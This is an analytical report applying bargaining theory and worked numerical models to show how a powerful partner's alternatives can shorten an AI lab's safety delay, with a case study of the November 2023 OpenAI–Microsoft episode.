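# How a powerful partner's alternatives weaken an AI lab's commitment to slow down

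## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. In early 2026 the computing for one training run at the frontier cost about $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. A company with no other large business to pay for this relies on richer ones: cloud providers that supply chips and data centres, investors, and customers that buy access in bulk. Some of the AI developers have also said that AI is advancing too fast. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its best models more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

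Suppose an AI lab decides to wait six months before training its next model because its researchers want more time to test the current one. Its largest backer is a cloud company that has invested billions in the lab, sells the lab's models to business customers, and has planned its own products around the new model. If nobody else can supply a model that strong, the backer can complain, offer money or wait. If it can get one elsewhere within three months, it can also use that supplier instead, and the lab managers who want to wait know this. The claim is that this option weakens the lab's promise to wait, even if the backer never mentions it.

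### Lab, partner and what each can fall back on

In this report, the *lab* is the company that wants to wait. The *partner* is a better-resourced company, or a government, that funds the lab, supplies it or buys from it. A *commitment to slow down* is the lab's promise to delay, pause or limit the development or release of more capable models for safety reasons, even though this puts the lab at a disadvantage.

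Some of these promises would hurt a partner more than others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out several options from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. One is a temporary pause during which all computing power serves customers. Another reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, 70 and 25 percent in the group's example. A third imposes a lag, say nine months, on the models that the lab uses for its own AI research. A cloud company that resells the lab's existing models might benefit from the first option for a while, since it would have more capacity to sell. It would not get this benefit if the freed computing power went to safety research instead.

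Bargaining theory distinguishes outside options from inside options, which everyday talk of "leverage" lumps together. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains them through the sale of a house. The owner would accept as little as £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so they have £20,000 of gain to divide. If a second buyer has made the owner a fixed offer, that offer is her *outside option*, which she gets only by ending the first talks for good. Her *inside option* is the pleasure of living in the house while she negotiates. The corresponding term in formal models is the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets while talks are stalled and nobody has left.

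The disagreement point between a lab and its partner is a stand-off in which neither has walked out. The partner keeps selling the current model, and the lab keeps using the partner's data centres, if the partner lets it. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites this remark as a sign of Microsoft's leverage. Such leverage is separate from having another model to turn to, and a partner that can make the stand-off painful enough for the lab may not need an alternative.

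A party can also *hedge*, which means spending money now to have a better outside option later. In Muthoo's example, a wife whose education would let her earn a living tends to get better terms in her marriage, even if she never takes a job. A cloud company hedges in a similar way when it recruits its own AI researchers while it still depends on a lab. Muthoo also warns that if both sides improve their outside options, separation may end up suiting both, and this applies to the cloud company and the lab too.

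A threat is *credible* if the party making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Having an alternative is not enough to make a partner's threat to leave credible. If the partner would lose more by leaving than by waiting six months, a well-informed lab can ignore the threat.

### What makes a promise bind

Announcing a delay does not by itself commit a lab to it in the bargaining sense, because the lab may still gain by backing down. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would still gain by paying $19,000. Suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than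 $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him. He would rather walk away, and since the seller knows this, the seller does best to accept $16,000.

Schelling also saw that the seller can undo the arrangement by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet. A contract of this kind mostly moves the negotiation to the third person, and it works to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has little reason to concede. The two best-known labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have people in roughly that position. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how both labs raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up for the company's mission. At Anthropic, though, investors can reach those individuals,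 because a supermajority of investors can remove them through what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

Vague wording can also let a lab avoid its commitment. Schelling argued that if a threat's trigger is unclear, both sides will share an interest, when the time comes, in finding that nobody has crossed it. A pledge to pause "if the risks become serious" has the same defect, because the lab and its partner would both benefit commercially from concluding that the risks are not serious yet.

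Most commitments outside textbooks are partial. The party can back down at a price, and Muthoo's rule is that the tactic works only if the price is high enough. For a lab, the comparison looks roughly like this. Let *b* be what it loses by breaking its promise (reputation, staff who resign, any penalty), *d* what the delay itself costs it, *L* what it loses if the partner leaves, and *p* its estimate of the chance that the delay will make the partner leave. If the partner would stay after a broken promise, the lab keeps its word when

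b > d + pL

In an invented example, breaking the promise costs the lab $2 billion, the delay costs $1 billion, and losing the partner costs $20 billion. The lab would keep its promise if there were no chance of the partner leaving, but would break it once it put that chance above 5 percent.

Schelling's house example depends on there being only one buyer and one seller. If a second buyer offers $18,000, the first buyer's bet is as firm as before, but he now loses the house because of it. Schelling noted that a firm position can go beyond what the other side can concede, causing negotiations to break down. This is more likely when the partner has a good alternative. The lab gives in if its promise to slow down is soft. If the promise is firm, the lab does slow down, but the partner leaves, and someone else may train the model on the original schedule.

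Schelling distinguished threats that only tell the other side what one will want to do anyway from threats that one would hate to carry out. A partner with an attractive alternative needs only the first kind, so it doesn't have to bind itself to anything. The lab's task is harder because it has to commit itself to acting against its own later interest.

### Three places to find another model

The partner can *absorb the team* by hiring the lab's leaders and researchers without buying the company, sometimes while also paying for a licence to the lab's technology (a licence-and-hire deal). In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft assured all of OpenAI's employees that it had positions for them. The partner can *build in house*. Microsoft has moved towards this too, and by September 2026 its Microsoft AI division had published a draft code of conduct for its own models,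 as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Or the partner can *buy from a second lab*, which becomes a second source, meaning another supplier able to deliver the same product.

These alternatives differ in how fast they work and how much they harm the lab. Hiring its team away could take days if the staff are willing, and it leaves the lab with little to bargain over. Building in house takes long preparation, so it helps only a partner that started well before the quarrel. Buying from another lab leaves the first one intact but poorer, and it works only if the other lab hasn't slowed down too.

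### The claim in five links

For a partner's alternatives to weaken a commitment to slow down, five things have to be true.

1. **Delay costs the partner.** The partner must lose sales, market position or share value while the lab waits. There is some reason to expect this. Samsung, which had neither built strong AI of its own nor teamed up with a start-up, lost over $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. But the link fails if the current model is good enough for the partner's customers, or if the partner fears an accident as much as the lab does.
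2. **The partner has an alternative.** At least one of the three must be available soon enough. A replacement that takes two years is no answer to a six-month pause.
3. **Using it would pay.** Switching has costs of its own, and a partner that owns a large share of the lab damages its own investment by leaving.
4. **The lab foresees this.** The people who decide on the pause must understand the partner's position. They may not. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests, and labels as speculation, that OpenAI's nonprofit board misjudged the power of employees and Microsoft in 2023 because it stood too far from the daily business.
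5. **The lab therefore promises less or gives way.** It might instead accept the loss, or have made its promise so costly to break that giving way is worse.

The claim requires all five links in the chain to hold. If each link had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The links are surely not independent, since a partner that suffers from delay has more reason to hedge, so the first link makes the second more likely. Even so, evidence for one link is not enough to support the whole claim.

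The fourth link also makes the claim hard to test. A lab that foresees its partner's reaction will write a weaker promise at the outset, so outsiders will see no threat, quarrel or broken pledge. The weak promise itself won't show that the partner influenced the lab, because a lab that never meant to slow down would write the same one.

### Pressure from rivals and pressure from a partner

The usual worry about voluntary pauses is instead that rivals will overtake a lab that stops. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early version of this worry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They counted willingness to delay a release as part of responsible development, argued that competition weakens each company's incentive to develop responsibly, and concluded that the companies face a collective action problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed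 of Frontier AI*, models labs racing for a commercial prize and treats the same worry as the industry's own objection to restraint.

Pressure from a partner arises inside the relationship, and it can exist without a close race. A lab two years ahead of every competitor could pause for six months without losing its lead, so rivals give it little reason to hurry. But its partner could still hire its researchers and continue the work with them. Conversely, a lab that funds itself and sells to thousands of small customers may have fierce rivals but no partner able to pressure it.

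Pressure from rivals and pressure from a partner also need different remedies. A common rule, one limit on speed that binds every developer, would address the pressure from rivals. If it covered only the specialised labs, it would not bind a partner that could build in house. The two pressures overlap in one respect, because a partner can buy from a second lab only if some rival has kept going.

### Who has argued that money prevents a slowdown

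Rosenbacke and colleagues state the general idea most bluntly. They cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with obligations lasting years. They write that this capital "bets on speed" and "will not let the companies slow down either". This is a short passage in a paper mostly about who has the authority to stop an AI system, and it names no investor who has blocked a slowdown. The mechanism is also different, because money already spent and valuations that assume fast growth would put pressure on a lab even if its funders had no alternatives. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the compatible point that labs depend heavily on continued market confidence because borrowing is far ahead of earnings.

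Rosenbacke and colleagues also see that this leverage could instead be used to strengthen supervision of labs. They want funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make independent supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power. A partner with many alternatives would be well placed to insist on this condition if it wanted to.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* comes closer to the partner's role. It discusses "superstakeholders", employees or suppliers who hold a valuable stake in the lab's future profits. The chapter argues that they have more power than ordinary shareholders because the lab cannot do without their skills or computing power, and that their stake turns this power against the lab's mission because it rewards growth and risk. If that is right, paying suppliers in cash instead of a stake should help, and the chapter discusses unusual forms of debt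 that could raise the money. Cash would help much less if the problem is that the supplier has alternatives. A cloud company with no shares in the lab might even leave more readily, because it would have no investment there to protect.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a related case, in which firms that build on a provider's AI models may pay the provider for extra safety training. The model concerns spending on safety, and a partner might welcome that spending for the sake of its own products but still object to a delay.

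Little has been written directly about how a partner's alternatives affect a promise to delay, so the argument has to draw on bargaining theory, the economics of contracts and suppliers, corporate law, and the experience of other industries in which a large customer could take its business elsewhere.

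## How an outside option changes a bargain over delay

Economists have two standard rules for predicting how two parties will divide a gain. Under the first, any improvement in a partner's outside option gets it a better deal. Under the second, an outside option has no effect until it is worth more than the partner would get anyway. A lab choosing how long to wait has a reason to wait less only under the second rule.

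### Nash's equal gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people who stand to gain from cooperating should each expect to get. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured each person's gain against what they would get without cooperating, then listed conditions that a sensible agreement should meet, without modelling the haggling itself. No other available deal should be better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. And if deals they would have passed over anyway become unavailable, they should still choose the same one. The only deal that meets all these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two gains.

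In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigned to these things, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If they could also use money, each would make the same money profit, and the goods would go to whoever valued them more. If Nash's values were dollars, Bill could keep the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, and a cash payment would leave each of them $9 ahead. Once the two can pay each other, they can choose the trade with the largest total gain and bargain separately over how to divide it. The strongest objection to the claim about AI labs depends on being able to separate these two decisions.

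For a lab and a partner dividing money, the calculation is short. Let *S* be the money, let *W* be what the partner gets if they fail to agree, and let the lab get nothing in that case. If the partner's share is *x*, the product of the two gains is (*x* − *W*)(*S* − *x*), which is largest at

x = W + (S − W)/2

The partner gets *W*, the value of its outside option, and the two split the rest equally, so each extra dollar of *W* raises the partner's total by 50 cents. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other.

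### Taking turns, with a door to walk out of

Nash's formula does not specify how the players reach an agreement. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, supplied a procedure. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Ray's lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* (2006) present the game as a fine example of the power of "subgame perfection", the requirement that every threat in a player's plan be credible.

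The players settle because waiting costs them money. Suppose each round of refusal shrinks the sum to a fraction *δ* of its value, and let *x* be the share the proposer can get. The other player could refuse and become the proposer, which is worth *δx* today. The proposer must therefore offer *δx* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *δx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*). If a round of waiting costs 10 percent of the sum, the proposer gets about 53 percent. If it costs 1 percent, the proposer gets just over 50 percent, and the advantage of going first nearly disappears.

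An equal split depends on the two players being equally patient. In a version where each player loses a fixed amount per round, Rubinstein proved that the player who loses less gets everything when proposing first. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, reaches an even split in a different model, where being tough risks ending the talks. The player with the bigger share loses more if the talks end, and so has less reason to be tough.

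Now let one player leave at any time and take *W* elsewhere. In the economics of the time, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton wrote in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), modellers had often put such an option into Nash's formula as if it were the disagreement point. A strategic analysis gives a different answer. With 100 to divide and *W* at 30, a partner that threatens to walk out on an offer of 50 is threatening to swap 50 for 30. The lab can ignore it. With *W* at 60 the threat is credible, and the lab has to offer 60, but it needn't offer more, because 60 is enough to keep the partner. When waiting costs little, the partner's share is

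the larger of S/2 and W

This is called the *outside option principle*. An outside option is *binding* if it is worth more than the share its owner would get without it. Nash's formula, with *W* as the disagreement point, would give the partner 65 in the first case and 80 in the second.

Both calculations can be right about the same cloud provider. Nash's formula applies to what the provider earns from another lab's model while it negotiates with the first lab, and the outside option principle applies to what it would earn if it dropped the first lab for good.

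### What people do with a good alternative

Binmore and his colleagues also compared the two predictions in an experiment and found that the strategic one performed well against the conventional formula. Their principle, known as the "deal-me-out solution", is still considered in experimental work. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, study it alongside Nash's solution and equal division.

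In a later experiment, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), Kahn and Murnighan combined the main variables of earlier studies, including the second mover's outside option and how fast the money shrank. The results largely contradicted the exact predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient, but behaviour did move in the predicted direction. Anbarci and Feltovich report in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position* (2017) that it moved by 48 to 88 percent of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

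Anbarci and Feltovich ran their own experiment at the University of Aberdeen with 176 subjects. Each subject earned a fallback payment of 15 pence for every string of letters they encoded, and pairs then bargained over £10. In some sessions, both sides made a single demand simultaneously. In others, they had about two minutes to exchange proposals. Pairs that failed to agree received their fallbacks, so theory predicts that a subject's share rises by 50 pence for each extra pound in their own fallback and falls by 50 pence for each extra pound in their partner's. Anbarci and Feltovich added the sizes of the two effects, so a score of 1 means that people used their bargaining position fully, as theory predicts.

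| Form of bargaining | Neither fallback above half the money | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Single simultaneous demands | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Free exchange of proposals | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Only the 0.82 is statistically compatible with bargainers making full use of their fallbacks. The other estimates seem to fall short because bargainers were drawn to an even split. When neither fallback was above half, 42 to 54 percent of agreements divided the money equally. When one was, its holder would have lost money by accepting an equal share of £5, and only 5 to 8 percent of agreements were equal. In an earlier experiment, *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) drew fallbacks at random, always below half the money, and also found a weak effect, with subjects responding about half as much as theory predicts.

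Neither study tests the outside option principle directly, because the fallbacks took effect when talks failed, which makes them disagreement points, but the results are still relevant. Under the principle, an option worth less than half the money is non-binding and should have no effect. In the studies, fallbacks below half moved the division somewhat, and people took a fallback much more seriously once it passed half. A cloud company with a mediocre alternative may therefore get slightly better terms than the principle predicts, while a good alternative should matter a lot.

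Some people don't use even a very good outside option. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which pairs bargained face to face and jointly signed a record of their agreement. Many split the money equally, even though one person could have had roughly 80 percent by refusing. Executives who have worked together for years might show similar restraint. But they also answer to shareholders, and the sums are several hundred million times larger than £10, so student behaviour is a weak guide here.

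### A lab that sets its delay first

None of these bargains includes a delay that one side can choose. Adding such a delay shows how the partner's alternative could affect a safety decision. The numbers below are invented, and each unit is $10 million.

The lab first announces a delay of *d* months. It and the partner then divide the money they can still make together, which is 100 − 4*d* because each month of delay costs the pair 4. They divide it equally unless the partner's outside option *W* is worth more than half. The lab has no other source of income. It cares about safety as well as money, and it values the delay at 6*d* − 0.2*d*². The first month is worth almost 6, and each further month is worth less, until by month 15 more waiting has no value. This value doesn't affect the later talks, because the delay is already settled and the two sides bargain only over money.

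Start with *W* = 30. As long as the partner's half is worth at least 30, the lab gets 50 − 2*d* in money. Adding the value of the delay gives it

50 + 4d − 0.2d²

which is largest at 10 months. There is then 60 to divide, each side takes 30, and the partner's option is worth exactly as much as its share. Could the lab do better by waiting longer? Past 10 months the partner would have to receive 30 whatever happened, so the whole cost of each extra month would fall on the lab, and it stops at 10.

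With *W* = 50 the partner's half is too small as soon as there is any delay at all. The lab has to pay it 50 and keeps 50 − 4*d*. Its total becomes

50 + 2d − 0.2d²

which is largest at 5 months.

A binding outside option shortens the lab's delay, even though the lab cares about safety as much as before and has the same project and partner. Without the option, the lab bore only half the loss from each month of delay, because the partner's share shrank too. A binding option fixes the partner's payoff, so each month now reduces the lab's payoff by 4 instead of 2. The lab stops waiting when another month is worth less to it than that loss, and it now reaches that point sooner.

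| Partner's outside option | Delay (months) | Partner's money | Lab's money | Lab's value of the delay | Lab's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or less | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 36 | 7 | 36 | 36 | 32.2 | 68.2 |
| 40 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 55 |

A better outside option shortens the delay only when its value is between 30 and 40. Below 30, it has no effect. Between 30 and 40, the lab shortens the delay by half a month for each unit, stopping where an equal share is just enough to keep the partner. From 40 to 50, the delay stays at 5 months and the partner takes more of the money. Someone who compared partners with options of 40 and 50 would find the same delay and might wrongly conclude that outside options don't matter.

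The option also limits how long a lab can wait and keep its partner. Once the delay has reduced the total, 100 − 4*d*, to less than *W*, the lab can't match the alternative even by giving up all the money. That happens after 17.5 months if *W* is 30 and after 12.5 months if *W* is 50. Suppose the lab had irrevocably committed to 15 months. It would keep the partner and have 10 left if *W* were 30, but it would lose the partner if *W* were 50. A lab free to decide would not wait 15 months in the second case, because that delay with no income is worth 45 to it, while waiting 5 months is worth 55.

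Other kinds of bargaining strength do not have this effect. Suppose the partner has no good alternative but is rich enough to sit out long talks, and so gets three quarters of the money. The lab then has less money at stake, so each month of delay costs it only 1, and it waits 12.5 months, longer than it would with an equal partner. The claim therefore requires the partner to have a good alternative, not just wealth.

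### When the effect disappears

Suppose that *W* is what the partner earns while talks are stalled. It is then a disagreement point, and Nash's formula applies. The partner gets *W* plus half of what is left, and the lab gets the other half, which shrinks by 2 for each month of delay however large *W* is. The lab therefore chooses 10 months whether *W* is 30 or 50, but its share of the 60 falls from 15 to 5. When *W* is 50, the lab's total is down to 45, which it could also get by waiting 15 months without a partner. If *W* rose any further, the lab would do better without the partner.

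In a real stand-off, each side can also affect what the other earns. The partner might restrict the lab's access to data centres, or the lab might stop helping the partner's customers. *W* is then no longer fixed. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* analyses talks in which the payoffs during a dispute depend on what both sides do. If the parties are patient enough, many outcomes are possible, some of them wasteful, and agreement can come late even when both parties are fully rational and informed. The theory therefore gives no single prediction for the length of the safety delay in such a case.

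A more damaging objection is that the lab and the partner could simply make a deal about the delay. If they can write one contract that covers both delay and payment, they should do what Bill and Jack would do with money: choose the delay that makes their combined total largest, then divide the proceeds. The combined total is

(100 − 4d) + (6d − 0.2d²) = 100 + 2d − 0.2d²

and it is largest at 5 months, whatever *W* is. With *W* at 30 the lab would otherwise wait 10 months, so the partner pays it to wait less. Halving the delay lowers its value to the lab by 15, from 40 to 25, but raises the money by 20, from 60 to 80. Any extra payment of between 15 and 20 to the lab leaves both better off. With *W* at 50 the lab waits 5 months anyway, and there is nothing to buy.

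On this view, the outside option never shortens the delay. It only lets the partner get the same outcome without paying for it. The objection also implies that the 10-month delay was wasteful for the lab and partner together, because the lab was shifting half of the cost onto the partner until the partner's alternative stopped it.

The objection holds only to the extent that such contracts are feasible. A contract about delay must define the model to be delayed and give the partner a way to check that the lab isn't slowing down under another name. Even simple bargains often fail. In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment, both sides could always gain by agreeing, yet 20 percent of the pairs who could exchange proposals reached no deal, as did 38 percent of those who made single demands. A lab may also refuse to sell time that it has promised the public for safety testing, since taking the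 money would show that the promise could be bought. If a lab will sell, its commitment was already weak before the partner had an alternative. The buyer's bet in Schelling's house sale had the same weakness, because the seller could pay to have it cancelled.

The calculation so far includes only the lab and its partner. Suppose that people outside the deal gain 2 for every month of delay, beyond any concern for them already included in the lab's own valuation. They might gain because governments have longer to prepare, or because independent researchers find faults that the lab would have missed. The total for everyone is now 100 + 4*d* − 0.2*d*², which is largest at 10 months. The lab with the poorly placed partner waits 10 months, while the lab with the well-placed partner waits only 5. A contract between the lab and its partner also produces a delay of 5 months, because outsiders have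 no say in it.

The lab's own choice of 10 months is right for everyone only because the 2 per month that the partner loses happens to equal the 2 per month that outsiders gain. If outsiders gain *g* per month, the best delay is 5 + 2.5*g* months. At *g* = 1 the best delay is 7.5 months, so a delay of 10 months is 2.5 too long and a delay of 5 is 2.5 too short. If outsiders gain nothing, 5 months is right. If they lose by waiting, say because a useful medical tool comes later, even 5 is too long. People who disagree about the danger of advanced AI will put different values on *g*, and they can't use bargaining theory to settle that disagreement.

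The claim therefore needs several assumptions. The lab must set the delay by itself and not sell part of it back to the partner. The partner's outside option must be binding, and it must be something the partner gets by leaving rather than income it has during the talks. Under these assumptions, a better option shortens the delay. Calling the shorter delay harmful also requires assuming that it hurts outsiders more than it benefits the partner.

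### When the lab doesn't know what the partner could get

The lab in the example knows *W* exactly, but real labs have to guess it because they don't see the partner's internal test results or its talks with other suppliers. The partner also has a reason to exaggerate *W*.

Suppose the partner's option is worth either 20 or 50, and the lab puts the chance of 50 at *q*. The lab will learn the true value when they divide the money, but it has to set the delay before then. It expects each month of delay to cost it 2 if the option is poor and 4 if it is good, or 2 + 2*q* on average, and it waits 10 − 5*q* months. If it thinks the two values are equally likely, it waits 7.5 months. A partner whose option is really worth 20 then gets 35 instead of 30, and the delay is two and a half months shorter than if the lab had known the option's value. An option worth 20 is not binding, so both changes come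 from the lab's uncertainty.

The lab may also be unable to tell whether the partner's alternative is real. Suppose the lab has waited 10 months, 60 remains to be divided, and the partner claims it can get 50 elsewhere. If the lab concedes 50, it keeps 10. If it offers 30 instead, it keeps 30 if the partner was bluffing, but if the partner was honest, the partner leaves and the lab has no income. Offering 30 is worth the risk as long as the lab thinks the chance that the partner is honest is below two thirds. Some labs that take this risk will misjudge the partner and lose it. With full information, the partner in this example never uses its outside option, so a departure may be a sign that someone misjudged.

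A partner's claim to have an outside option should not shift the lab's estimate much, since a partner without one would say the same. Kahn and Murnighan saw something like this in their experiment: players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect it. Exaggeration can still help the partner if the lab tends to compromise. Yu and fellow economists document that people in real negotiations favour offers halfway between the two latest ones. If the lab offers 30 and the partner demands 50, that habit leads to 40, even if the partner exaggerated its demand.

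An outside option can also hurt its owner when the other side has private information. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the goods. A buyer with a low valuation can show this by being slow to respond, but has less room to delay if the seller can break off and sell on the open market. Buyers with high valuations are then no longer certain to accept the first offer, and the seller ends up worse off for having the option. The same could happen to a cloud company that is known to lose patience quickly. A lab that truly cannot finish its safety tests any faster would normally prove it by holding out, but this partner might leave first.

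### Paying for an option and never using it

Any partner can claim to have an alternative, so one that wants the lab to believe it has to spend money on one. This hedging both informs the lab and raises *W*.

Suppose the partner's outside option starts at *W* = 20 and the partner can raise it to 50 by spending 12. The lab sees the spending and shortens its delay from 10 months to 5, which raises the partner's payoff from 30 to 50. After paying for the hedge, the partner is 8 better off without having left or threatened to leave, and the lab is 15 worse off. Shortening the delay was worth 5 to the pair and the hedge cost 12, so together they lose 7, but the partner would still make the investment.

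Raising *W* from 20 to 30 brings the partner nothing, because the outside option still doesn't bind. Beyond 30, each further unit of *W* adds a full unit to the partner's payoff. If *W* were a disagreement point instead, every unit would add half a unit, including those below 30. A partner that expects the threshold to apply should therefore build an alternative worth more than 30 or none at all. Outsiders can treat a serious alternative as weak evidence that the partner wants bargaining power, since a company may also build its own models to sell them. The incentive to invest also depends on who owns the data centres and the models, which is the subject of the economic theory of ownership.

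Building an outside option may offend the other side. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied a seller who could invest in an outside option purely to bargain better. If both sides cared only about money, the seller would gain by investing. They suspected that buyers would see the investment as opportunistic and become less generous, and their results broadly supported this. A lab whose partner is openly building a replacement might share less of its research, or start looking for a fallback of its own. The partner has to weigh these risks against the 8 it gains in the example, and would have some reason to keep the replacement secret. But a replacement the lab doesn't know about cannot shorten the delay, because the lab sets its schedule by what it believes the partner could do.

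## Absorbing the team: OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2023

The fastest way for a partner to replace a lab is to hire its staff. A lab can own its models and lease data centres for years, but its researchers can resign at short notice and take what they know about training large models with them. Economists call human capital inalienable for this reason. Contracts don't do much to stop researchers from leaving for a competitor in California, where OpenAI is based, because state law voids most clauses that forbid it.

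OpenAI's structure made the problem worse for anyone there who might want to slow down. The founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into a new for-profit subsidiary, according to a judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), published on FindLaw. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, but employees could now earn a capped return from it, which gave the people who built the models a financial stake in its growth.

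### What a hiring threat needs

A partner that threatens to hire a lab's team must be able to put the team back to work. The researchers would need computing power on the scale they are used to, and the right to build on the lab's existing models so they didn't have to start again. Microsoft could offer both in November 2023. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider under the 2019 agreement that the court's order describes, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. It would also have had to match the staff's pay, including their unvested shares.

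It is harder to get people to move together. A researcher who leaves alone for a new employer loses the colleagues who make the work possible, while one who stays behind when everyone else leaves loses them too. Suppose working with the whole team is worth *a* to an employee, a share *n* of the team moves, and the old job is better by *k* in every other respect, such as pay. Staying is then worth *k* + *a*(1 − *n*) and moving is worth *an*, so moving is better when

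n > 1/2 + k/(2a)

With *a* at 10 and *k* at 4, an employee should follow only if more than 70 percent of the team goes. If the new employer matches the old job in every other respect, *k* falls to zero and the threshold drops to half the team. Everyone staying and everyone leaving can both be stable outcomes, depending on what employees expect each other to do. A public list of names can change those expectations quickly.

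### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday 17 November 2023 the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit and reconstructed what followed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, phoned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Brockman resigned within hours. By that night, the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

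Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman early Saturday to say he had an idea. At 8:25 that evening he forwarded a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could take in Altman and whoever came with him.

The board was looking for an alternative of its own. That weekend, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a forum copy of selected pages. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified in October 2025 that he didn't know which side had made the first approach. He said he opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.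 A merger would have given the board new managers, but not necessarily the loyalty of the existing staff.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday the staff answered with an open letter, which more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They wrote that they might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

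The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee could therefore want Altman back without having a view on AI safety or wanting to work for Microsoft.

By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return and texting Nadella and Scott to ask which new directors they could accept. Late that evening OpenAI announced that he would come back as chief executive under a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo had served on the board that dismissed Altman.

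### The backup plan in court

Much of this became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge dismissed all of them, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft. So no court has ruled on whether Microsoft forced the board to reinstate Altman. The evidence is sworn testimony and internal messages, and Musk's lawyers selected many of the messages to support his case.

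News reports disagree about how far Microsoft had got in setting up the subsidiary by the weekend. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that it was already established on the morning after the dismissal, while The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the legal work was finished within 24 hours. Smith's message to Altman, which GeekWire quotes, is better evidence than either. When he sent it, about 32 hours after the dismissal, the papers were ready, but Microsoft could not file them until the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft still had to put money into the company and, in Smith's words, "take all the other steps needed to operationalize this". It had made its offer believable in a day and a half, but moving hundreds of researchers would have taken longer.

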